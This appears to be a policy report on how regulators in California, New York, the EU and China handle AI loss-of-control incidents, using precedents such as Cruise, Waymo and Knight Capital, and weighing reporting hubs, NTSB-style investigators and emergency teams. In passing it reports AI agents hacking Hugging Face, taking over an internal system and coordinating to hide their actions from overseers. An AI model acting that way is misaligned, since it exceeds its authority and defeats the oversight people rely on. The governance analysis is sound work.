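Most of these powers apply whatever technology a company uses. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) studied the FAA in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They concluded that the agency probably needs no new powers over AI on board aircraft, because an aircraft cannot legally fly without FAA certification. They favour relying on existing regulators, at least in the near term, because a new AI agency could take years to fund and staff. They also expect it to be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry.

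A permit also puts the burden of proof on the company. The California DMV only has to decide that a company's cars are unsafe, and the company then has to show that it has fixed them. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had to stretch export law to get Anthropic's models withdrawn in June.

### Cruise, October 2023

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes an accident in San Francisco at about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023. A car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. Without anyone telling it to, the taxi then tried to pull over, which is routine and usually sensible after a crash. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the taxi travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

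The next day, Cruise showed state officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension stayed in force meanwhile, and police could impound any car that kept operating. Cruise said it would stop all driverless operations in the city, according to the local broadcaster KQED.

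The federal follow-up took longer. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

Three weeks is too long to leave a dangerous system running, and the DMV had the full video for the last 11 days of that period. But the permit gave the DMV a quick way to penalise concealment. Australia had no similar way to penalise OpenAI, which knew about the Medicare incident for 29 days before telling anyone in the country.

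California has since dealt with part of the speed problem. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also require a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its records system has no similar emergency hotline to an AI developer.

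### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker whose trading software ran out of control for 45 minutes. The software was not AI, but the incident is probably the best precedent for an agent that places trades nobody requested.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), an obsolete function on that server could no longer tell when an order was complete, so when the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven updated servers, which made those servers malfunction too.

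While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The SEC issued its order on 16 October 2013, more than 14 months later. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of its loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The investigation was useful, but Knight itself had stopped the software. No regulator could realistically have understood the fault and ordered a shutdown within 45 minutes. The SEC can suspend trading in a stock, but suspending a broker generally requires notice and a hearing.

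The SEC's most relevant power was a rule already in force. Since July 2011, the rule had required brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders, keep a written description of them for inspectors, and have their chief executive certify them every year. It didn't prevent Knight's failure. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the controls were adequate without considering that this software might malfunction, and the chief executive signed a certificate that lacked the statements the rule required. The SEC also found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A similar rule would be valuable for companies that run AI agents, provided that inspectors tested the off switch as well as reading the documents.

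### Waymo, November 2026

The regulator moved much faster in a more recent case involving Waymo's driverless taxis. On 5 November three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, not only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

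The order was also well targeted, since Waymo could keep running on ordinary streets, where the DMV had not identified the same danger. The June order to Anthropic, by contrast, cut off every customer.

Finding a lasting repair has been harder. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for entering closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). By October its cars were entering them again, and in November it announced another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a remedy that would let them return.

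An earlier recall, over cars that passed stopped school buses, also seems to have fallen short. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully installed the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The installation had finished almost a year before the inquiry opened.

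A regulator can therefore contain an AI system without understanding why it fails, as long as the dangerous activity is easy to identify and forbid. Deciding when to let the system resume takes more knowledge. NHTSA and the DMV depend heavily on Waymo's own explanation, and the company has been wrongly confident in its repairs at least once.

### Who understands the software

Corrigan and colleagues found a similar weakness at the FAA. Its software approval process relies on "repeatable and deterministic results", meaning the same input should always produce the same output, but AI systems often don't work that way. The FAA also did not appear to employ the experts it would need to rewrite the process.

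In July 2024, Corrigan and colleagues pointed to President Biden's 2023 AI order as a possible source of new specialists across government, but the order has since been revoked. The FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aviation soon after their paper, but there is little public evidence that it has since hired the specialists it lacked. NHTSA may have even less expertise than it did then, since layoffs in February 2025 reportedly took several of the few people it had working on automated driving.

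When short of staff, the FAA has let outside parties, including manufacturers, do some of its certification work. Corrigan and colleagues noted that watchdogs had warned for years about poor supervision of this work, and that these lapses had contributed to safety incidents involving Boeing aircraft. Relying on an AI developer to diagnose its own agent would carry much the same risk.

CAISI could lend specialists to regulators instead, and this would be a good use of them. A regulator that already knows how to ground an aircraft or restrict a broker needs perhaps two or three people who can read an agent's logs. But CAISI is too small to lend staff to several regulators at once.

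### An agent that crosses sectors

Dividing responsibility among sector regulators gets harder when one agent works in several industries. Suppose a hospital chain's purchasing agent replaces a prescribed drug with a cheaper one, sells some of the chain's investments to pay for a bulk order, and sends a driverless lorry down a closed road to collect it. Pharmacy, securities and road-safety officials might each learn of one incident without knowing that the same agent had caused all three.

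Each sector regulator could act against the business it oversees. Regulators could make a pharmacy quarantine a drug, make a broker freeze an account, or revoke a lorry operator's permit. But none of them licenses the AI's developer, whose model might be doing similar work for hundreds of other customers. Corrigan and colleagues accept that some general-purpose systems, including certain chatbots, may not fall neatly under any existing agency.

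A regulator could still lead if most of the harm were in its own industry. If the harm were spread more evenly across industries, the regulators would need another body to connect the reports and deal with the developer.

### One event, several reports

Companies already have to report many cybersecurity incidents to more than one agency. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, of which 48, from 27 agencies, require incident reports. Eight agencies have 15 of these reporting requirements in finance, though no company is likely to be subject to all of them.

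GAO held a panel on the problem with six industry representatives on 16 July 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of the panel, gives the deadlines that financial firms described for a single incident:

- 72 hours to the regulator of credit unions
- 24 to 72 hours to CISA under its pending rule, depending on the type of incident
- four business days under the SEC's disclosure rules.

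Each set of rules also defines an incident differently. Participants in GAO's earlier panels said that filing duplicate reports left them less time to respond to the incident. This is plausible, particularly for a small firm where the same person files the reports and repairs the network. However, the participants had an interest in lighter regulation, and six or seven people cannot speak for whole industries.

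Overlap between regulators also has some value. The DMV discovered that Cruise's account was incomplete by exchanging information with another agency. If only one agency had received the account, it might have accepted the first video.

The easiest improvement would be to let a company send one report that every relevant agency receives. Electric utilities can already do something similar, according to Ampyx Cyber, by using an Energy Department form to meet a separate reporting standard. GAO noted that CISA intends to explore a similar arrangement for financial firms. Like CISA's own form, a shared form would need a question about whether an AI system acted without instructions.

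### Inside an AI laboratory

Sector regulators can do the least when an incident stays inside a developer's own systems. OpenAI did not need a federal permit to run the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, or to restart them on 7 July after its agents had taken over an internal system. No agency therefore had a permit to suspend or a routine right to inspect the logs.

The Federal Trade Commission is probably the closest thing AI developers have to a regulator. It can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries and demand documents, so it could act if a developer misled customers about its safety precautions. But it does not license AI models or inspect laboratories, and its investigations usually take months. It could perhaps have examined OpenAI's conduct afterwards, but it had no ready way to keep the tests stopped on 7 July.

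## What happens where the law already names a body to be told?

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to a named body, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. China has added AI to its national emergency plan and has strict reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents in general. So far, only one report is known to have reached any of these bodies, which OpenAI sent to the European Commission about a hijacked German wiki. California decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold.

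| | California | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | AI Act and its code of practice | National emergency plan and later rules |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | None named for AI; the Cyberspace Administration for cybersecurity incidents |
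| Is loss of control reportable? | Only if it causes death or injury | Much as in California | Only through its results, such as a serious security breach | Official guidance names the risk, but no rule makes it reportable as such |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 1 to 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents |
| Staff and expertise | Emergency managers and a cyber centre, with little AI expertise | Financial and cyber supervisors; the AI office is new | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them on model safety | A large cyber regulator and a national response team |
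| What it may order | Nothing | Apparently no shutdowns; it can make rules | Documents, access to a model, and withdrawal from the EU market | Suspension of a service, among much else |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes | The cybersecurity duty is; the AI emergency guidelines are voluntary |

### California's threshold

SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Four kinds of event qualify:

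- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

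The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, and the state said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI's internal takeover of 5 July might have fallen under the fourth heading, which doesn't require an injury. But a developer has to recognise both the deception and the increased risk before it can report them, and OpenAI's staff had treated the takeover largely as a security fault.

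State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. He has a good case on this subject, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This trigger is close to the October 2026 definition of a control incident, although a developer could still have disputed the risk. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

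OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the takeover a week earlier, which involved only OpenAI's own systems.

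If the 15-day deadline stayed the same, the amendment would also have changed little in July. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company had told the public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so a report to Cal OES would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Australia. But SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and doesn't list foreign governments, so Australia would have had to rely on the federal government to pass the news on.

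### Three other recipients

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found the text of New York's law nearly identical to California's, apart from a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, against $1 million in California. The amended law sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has received cyber incident reports from banks within 72 hours since 2017, and its staff are used to questioning banks about them, though it is an unusual place to send reports of AI incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

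Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

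A voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. Developers that sign it promise a first report within two days if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The code's examples of a breach include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, so one of the worst kinds of control incident is reportable before anyone is hurt. Zhang and colleagues note that under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that haven't signed, including Meta, must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

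The code lists loss of control among four catastrophic risks that developers must assess. Reporting an event is a separate duty, however, and an agent that disabled its own monitoring without doing further damage would probably not trigger it. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face tests was already public and the other would never be, so OpenAI might have had to report only the public model's part in the incident to the AI Office.

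China approaches the subject through emergency management. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. A separate governance framework, updated the same month, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Neither the guidelines nor the framework is binding. Zhang and colleagues judged that China's existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and security, and much less with catastrophic risks.

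The binding duty to report comes from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report larger incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules cover software defects as well as attacks, so a company would probably have to report damage to its network caused by an AI agent acting against instructions. As in the American rules for infrastructure operators, the duty falls mainly on whoever runs the affected network. A developer whose agent damaged another company's network could argue that it had nothing to report.

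Chinese officials have already acted against an AI agent, however. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a small but real case of an agent departing from what its users intended. There is no sign that a developer's report prompted the restrictions. Regulators saw a risky product spreading and used their authority over these organisations, much as CISA could with American civilian agencies. The restrictions protected users there but did not affect copies running elsewhere.

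### Reports so far, and what came of them

No report of a critical safety incident in California has become public. That is weak evidence that nobody has filed one, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. New York's reporting duty has not begun. No AI incident report to the Chinese authorities appears to be public.

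The European Commission has not announced any measure following OpenAI's report about the German wiki. It may have asked questions in private, or decided that none were needed. A hijacked wiki is minor compared with the harms the Act lists, and OpenAI may have reported it partly because the company was under close scrutiny by then.

The most forceful official response to the summer's incidents has come from state attorneys general, using consumer and business laws that have nothing to do with incident reports. In August several states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A company can refuse such a demand, and OpenAI had stopped the hacking tests weeks earlier. Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation under the state's consumer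 protection laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, seeking civil penalties and a court order to make it change its practices (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute from the nineteenth century. Its caption does not mention SB 53, the new law written for dangerous AI models.

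Bonta also appears to have had trouble getting information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. According to Lecher, Bonta said the company had failed to give details of dozens of other incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. But if the state's chief law officer struggled to get answers with a subpoena, Cal OES would probably do worse without one.

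Even basic facts are in dispute, including which company alerted the other. California Attorney General Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face.

SB 53 does require large developers to send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a framework that includes how they would handle a model that got around its overseers. Here too the state depends on the companies' diligence. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only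 the attorney general can seek a penalty, and $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

### One incident in California

Suppose an agent being tested at an AI company breaks into a California hospital's network without being instructed to and corrupts the hospital's medication records. A patient gets the wrong dose and is injured. On a Monday, the company's engineers discover that the agent was theirs.

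This should count as a loss of control under SB 53 because somebody was hurt, though the law doesn't define the term and a lawyer might question whether it covers an agent in a test. If the engineers see an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority. That could be the local police, who would then have to work out whom to call. If the engineers think the danger has passed, the company has 15 days to tell Cal OES.

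Companies file the report through a web portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could complete the form truthfully without mentioning that the agent was still running.

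Cal OES must then review the report. SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and requires no particular action afterwards.

The cyber centre could still help the hospital a good deal. Its founding statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives it a response team and the job of warning companies and public bodies about cyberattacks. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security are members, so either might hear about the incident quickly. Cal OES also runs a round-the-clock warning centre, which CAISI can't offer. These resources make an emergency office a more sensible choice than it first appears, at least for incidents with outside victims.

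Cal OES can do little about the agent itself, because it can't demand the company's logs or order the company to stop the test. The quickest way to get an order would probably be for the attorney general to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take a day or two. The governor could proclaim a state of emergency and issue orders, but only in conditions of disaster or extreme peril, and one injured patient would not be enough. SB 53 doesn't trigger either step. A Cal OES employee could therefore read the report and the state could do nothing more, leaving the company to decide what to do about the agent.

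Cal OES might also lack the staff. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) listed incident response capacity among ten gaps the centre was trying to close. LAist reported that a state audit had criticised the office for late reviews of past disasters, and that a staff shortage was part of the reason for the delays. But Michael Chen has since joined the office, so it has at least one person who knows the subject well. He co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. According to that report, California still has to decide how to sort incoming incident reports.

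### The same incident in the EU

If the hospital were in Lyon and the model were already on sale in Europe, the company would have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of the hospital's operations, or five days if the incident counted only as a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines are much better than 15 days, but slow if the agent is still changing medication records.

The AI Office could do much more with the report than Cal OES. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can require documents from the developer, get access to the model to evaluate it, and bring in independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about a risk across the EU, it can request safety measures. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that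 ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers suit a dangerous product better than an emergency. An evaluation takes time, and the developer has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it. Withdrawing the model from the European market would stop customers there from using it, but the test agent would keep running in California. The AI Office isn't known to have staff on duty overnight, and it has no technicians to send to Lyon, where the hospital would call France's cybersecurity agency. Official action in the EU would probably be limited to a serious inquiry and perhaps a restriction on sales. As in California, it would be up to the developer whether the agent was switched off that week.

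### What a report is for

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, makes the general objection that "reporting is not response". It points out that governments have playbooks for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and procedures for nuclear threats, but almost nothing for AI. No federal plan covers what should happen once an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. This slightly overstates the gap, since existing cyber plans would still help a hospital hacked by an AI system. But the objection is correct about dealing with the AI system itself, and the Californian example shows why that matters.

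SB 53's deadline, form and powers suit gathering evidence about AI risks, but not responding to dangerous models. A defender of the law could argue that response was never its main purpose. Singer and colleagues present it as a way to gather evidence so that later policy can be better, and a fifteen-day deadline and an annual summary are adequate for that. But the California legislature also wrote into the law that timely reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous models.

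In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that governments should first decide what they want reports for: "What actions and decisions is such information supposed to drive?" The answer should determine both the deadline and the questions on the form. He was writing about ordinary cyber incidents. A federal count found 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting them, and only three of 22 agencies accepted another agency's form. India requires reports within six hours. Healey thinks attempts to harmonise such rules will fail until governments understand their own needs.

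AI reporting is new enough to avoid some of this, but the four arrangements already have deadlines ranging from one hour to 15 days, with no obvious difference in purpose to explain the range. If the aim is to learn how models fail, the recipient needs detailed logs and a definition of an incident that includes near-misses, and it can wait a few weeks for the logs. Punishing carelessness requires evidence that will stand up in court, which is why Bonta's subpoena has mattered more than the portal.

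Stopping an agent calls for a much shorter report, sent within hours and before anyone is sure of the cause. It should cover whether the agent is still running, whose computers it has reached, and who at the developer can switch it off. SB 53's form requires none of this information. The report would also need to go to someone who could act on it, or who had a standing arrangement to wake the person who could.

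## Should there be a new body for AI incidents?

A new body could collect reports, investigate incidents afterwards, or help to stop an agent that is still running. Most proposals are for the first two jobs, and several would give them to an existing agency. The case for a new body is strongest for investigation, because an agency that tested the model or managed the emergency would otherwise be examining its own work.

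| Job | When it matters | What it needs most | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house for reports | All the time | Companies' trust, and people to sort the reports | NASA's reporting system for pilots |
| Investigator | From the first day, then for months | Independence, and power to compel evidence | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| Emergency team | The first hours | Specialists on call, and an official who can act on their advice | The Energy Department's nuclear emergency teams |

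### Collecting reports

The fullest plan for a clearing house is in *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists. It proposes that Congress create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, where companies, researchers and members of the public could report accidents, security breaches and situations likely to cause harm. The form would require very little information, and people could hide their names from everyone except the hub's staff. A company that let the hub circulate a redacted version of its report would get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports. That is a good incentive, since developers build similar models and probably have similar failures.

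Croxton and colleagues would put the hub at NIST, which works with companies on standards and doesn't punish them. They passed over CISA because they doubted it had the expertise for harms such as algorithmic discrimination or chemical weapons. That reason is weaker for control incidents, many of which involve computer networks. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Even the low estimate is as much as CAISI's whole allocation.

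Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill from July, proposes a similar scheme. NIST, working with CISA, would have a year to set up voluntary reporting and a public database. Staff would group all reports of one event under a single identifier and try to identify its causes. In July, this might have brought together the evidence held separately by Hugging Face and OpenAI, if both companies had chosen to report. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident, which would catch mistakes but also let the company argue for softer wording. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to design tests and best practices, but the board would have no duty to investigate or respond to incidents.

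Other bills would make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to send the commerce secretary a first report and add to it as they learned more, according to his office. This suits a control incident well, because a company can report before it knows the cause. Commerce could also pass the reports to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combines incident reporting with risk management and independent audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Unlike California's law, it would treat a developer's loss of control of a model as reportable even if nobody was hurt.

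A national database of AI incidents has broad support among policy groups. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Future Society, the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and a Stanford institute among its backers. But a database doesn't require a new agency. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Corrigan and colleagues' paper on aviation, proposes that the White House budget office lead a working group of existing regulators. The group would agree on a common form, a submission portal and follow-up procedures, and regulators would try these out before Congress made reporting mandatory. CSET would also set a threshold so that trivial incidents, such as an AI system jamming a printer, wouldn't have to be reported. This plan is cheap and would cover hospitals and brokers, but AI laboratories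 have no sector regulator to send the form to, so Commerce would have to take their reports.

Any clearing house also has to decide whether to accept reports of ordinary hacks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, leaves out incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. That makes sense for a study of how models fail, but a clearing house should accept both kinds of report and sort them later, because a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its records can't tell whether an outsider or the model itself is responsible.

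### An investigator with the power to demand evidence

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents. The company replied three weeks later without providing the logs, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). The office called the response insufficient. Casar could do little more, since a single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena.

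An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. This is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it first, but it seems right about the break-ins Anthropic discovered in its own records. In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the administration for a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors, but that would have been a single inquiry.

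Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena want a permanent federal investigator, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They proposed it after METR reviewed the break-in and found that hundreds of coordinated agents took steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had agreed to that review, so a voluntary investigation can evidently produce uncomfortable findings, but the next developer may not agree to one. Under the proposal, the investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an inquiry only after a clear trigger and limit it to the incident. One agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several inquiries at once.

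The proposed model for a new body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It keeps a team on call at all hours. Operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena what they won't hand over. Airlines and manufacturers may join the fact-finding because they know the aircraft, but their lawyers and insurers may not. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154, nobody can use the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for engineers to talk. The board cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a rule. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

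The NTSB has needed its independence from the FAA. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. One contributing factor was the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. An investigator inside the FAA might have found it harder to report that failure.

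The same case shows how slow this approach is. The final report came out on 17 February 2026, more than a year after the crash. The House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026) presented a bill that its sponsors said addressed all 50 recommendations. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reports that in late July the NTSB's chair was still pressing Congress to enact all of them and end a months-long standoff. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a report is still useful after a year, but an AI developer may have replaced the AI model involved several times by then.

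The NTSB doesn't always wait that long. Six weeks after the collision, it urgently recommended keeping helicopters off part of the route when certain runways were in use, and the FAA acted within days. An AI investigator would have to work mostly this way, issuing short interim findings that other developers could check against their own logs. A warning in late July that agents had been leaving one another messages in a software store would have helped those developers more than a perfect account the following summer.

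### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried something like an NTSB for computers. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the department launched it the following February. Its members were senior officials and private security experts who had other jobs, and the board could not issue subpoenas.

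The board still did some good work. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the Microsoft email accounts of senior American officials. In a report published in April 2024, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had cooperated, and its president accepted responsibility for the failings before Congress that June. The company may have been so helpful because it had a huge government business to protect. A developer with few federal contracts might refuse to cooperate.

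The board existed only because the executive branch wanted it to. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then reviewing the Salt Typhoon hacks, in which Chinese spies had broken into American telephone companies, and the inquiry ended without a report. An AI investigator that depended on the executive branch in the same way could lose its members while it was examining a company close to the White House, or a model that the government's own testers had approved.

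A statute would give more protection, but not complete protection. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The NTSB still published its findings on the Washington collision, including its criticism of the FAA. It was probably able to do so because it had its own budget, permanent investigators and duties set by Congress.

In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, lawmakers revived the idea in a bipartisan bill that would create a board to review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Covering both is sensible, because investigators often won't know at the start whether they are dealing with an attack, a control incident or an ordinary fault. The bill's value will depend mainly on whether the board gets subpoena power and its own staff, which its predecessor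 lacked.

### Help during the incident

There are far fewer proposals for a team that would act while an agent is loose. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, noted that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on responding to it. Gruetzemacher's framework starts with containing the system and neutralising the threat, then making infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

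In October 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, called for an AI Lead Rapid Response Team in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The team would coordinate responses to AI threats in commercial, government and military systems, but most of its six core activities are slower work, such as keeping a list of alerts and risks, developing tests, spreading good practice, training federal employees and guiding research. The paper's examples of risks include fake videos and systems that leak users' information. A team with all these duties would be mainly a clearing house, and its emergency work would have to compete with the rest.

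The committee's plan for setting it up is more useful. Commerce would lead several departments in sponsoring the team at an existing federally funded research centre, which would avoid waiting for a new agency. The precedent is the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency created at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 after a student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended. According to the committee, that team had basic capabilities within several months. It could coordinate and advise but couldn't give orders, and CISA now supports its work.

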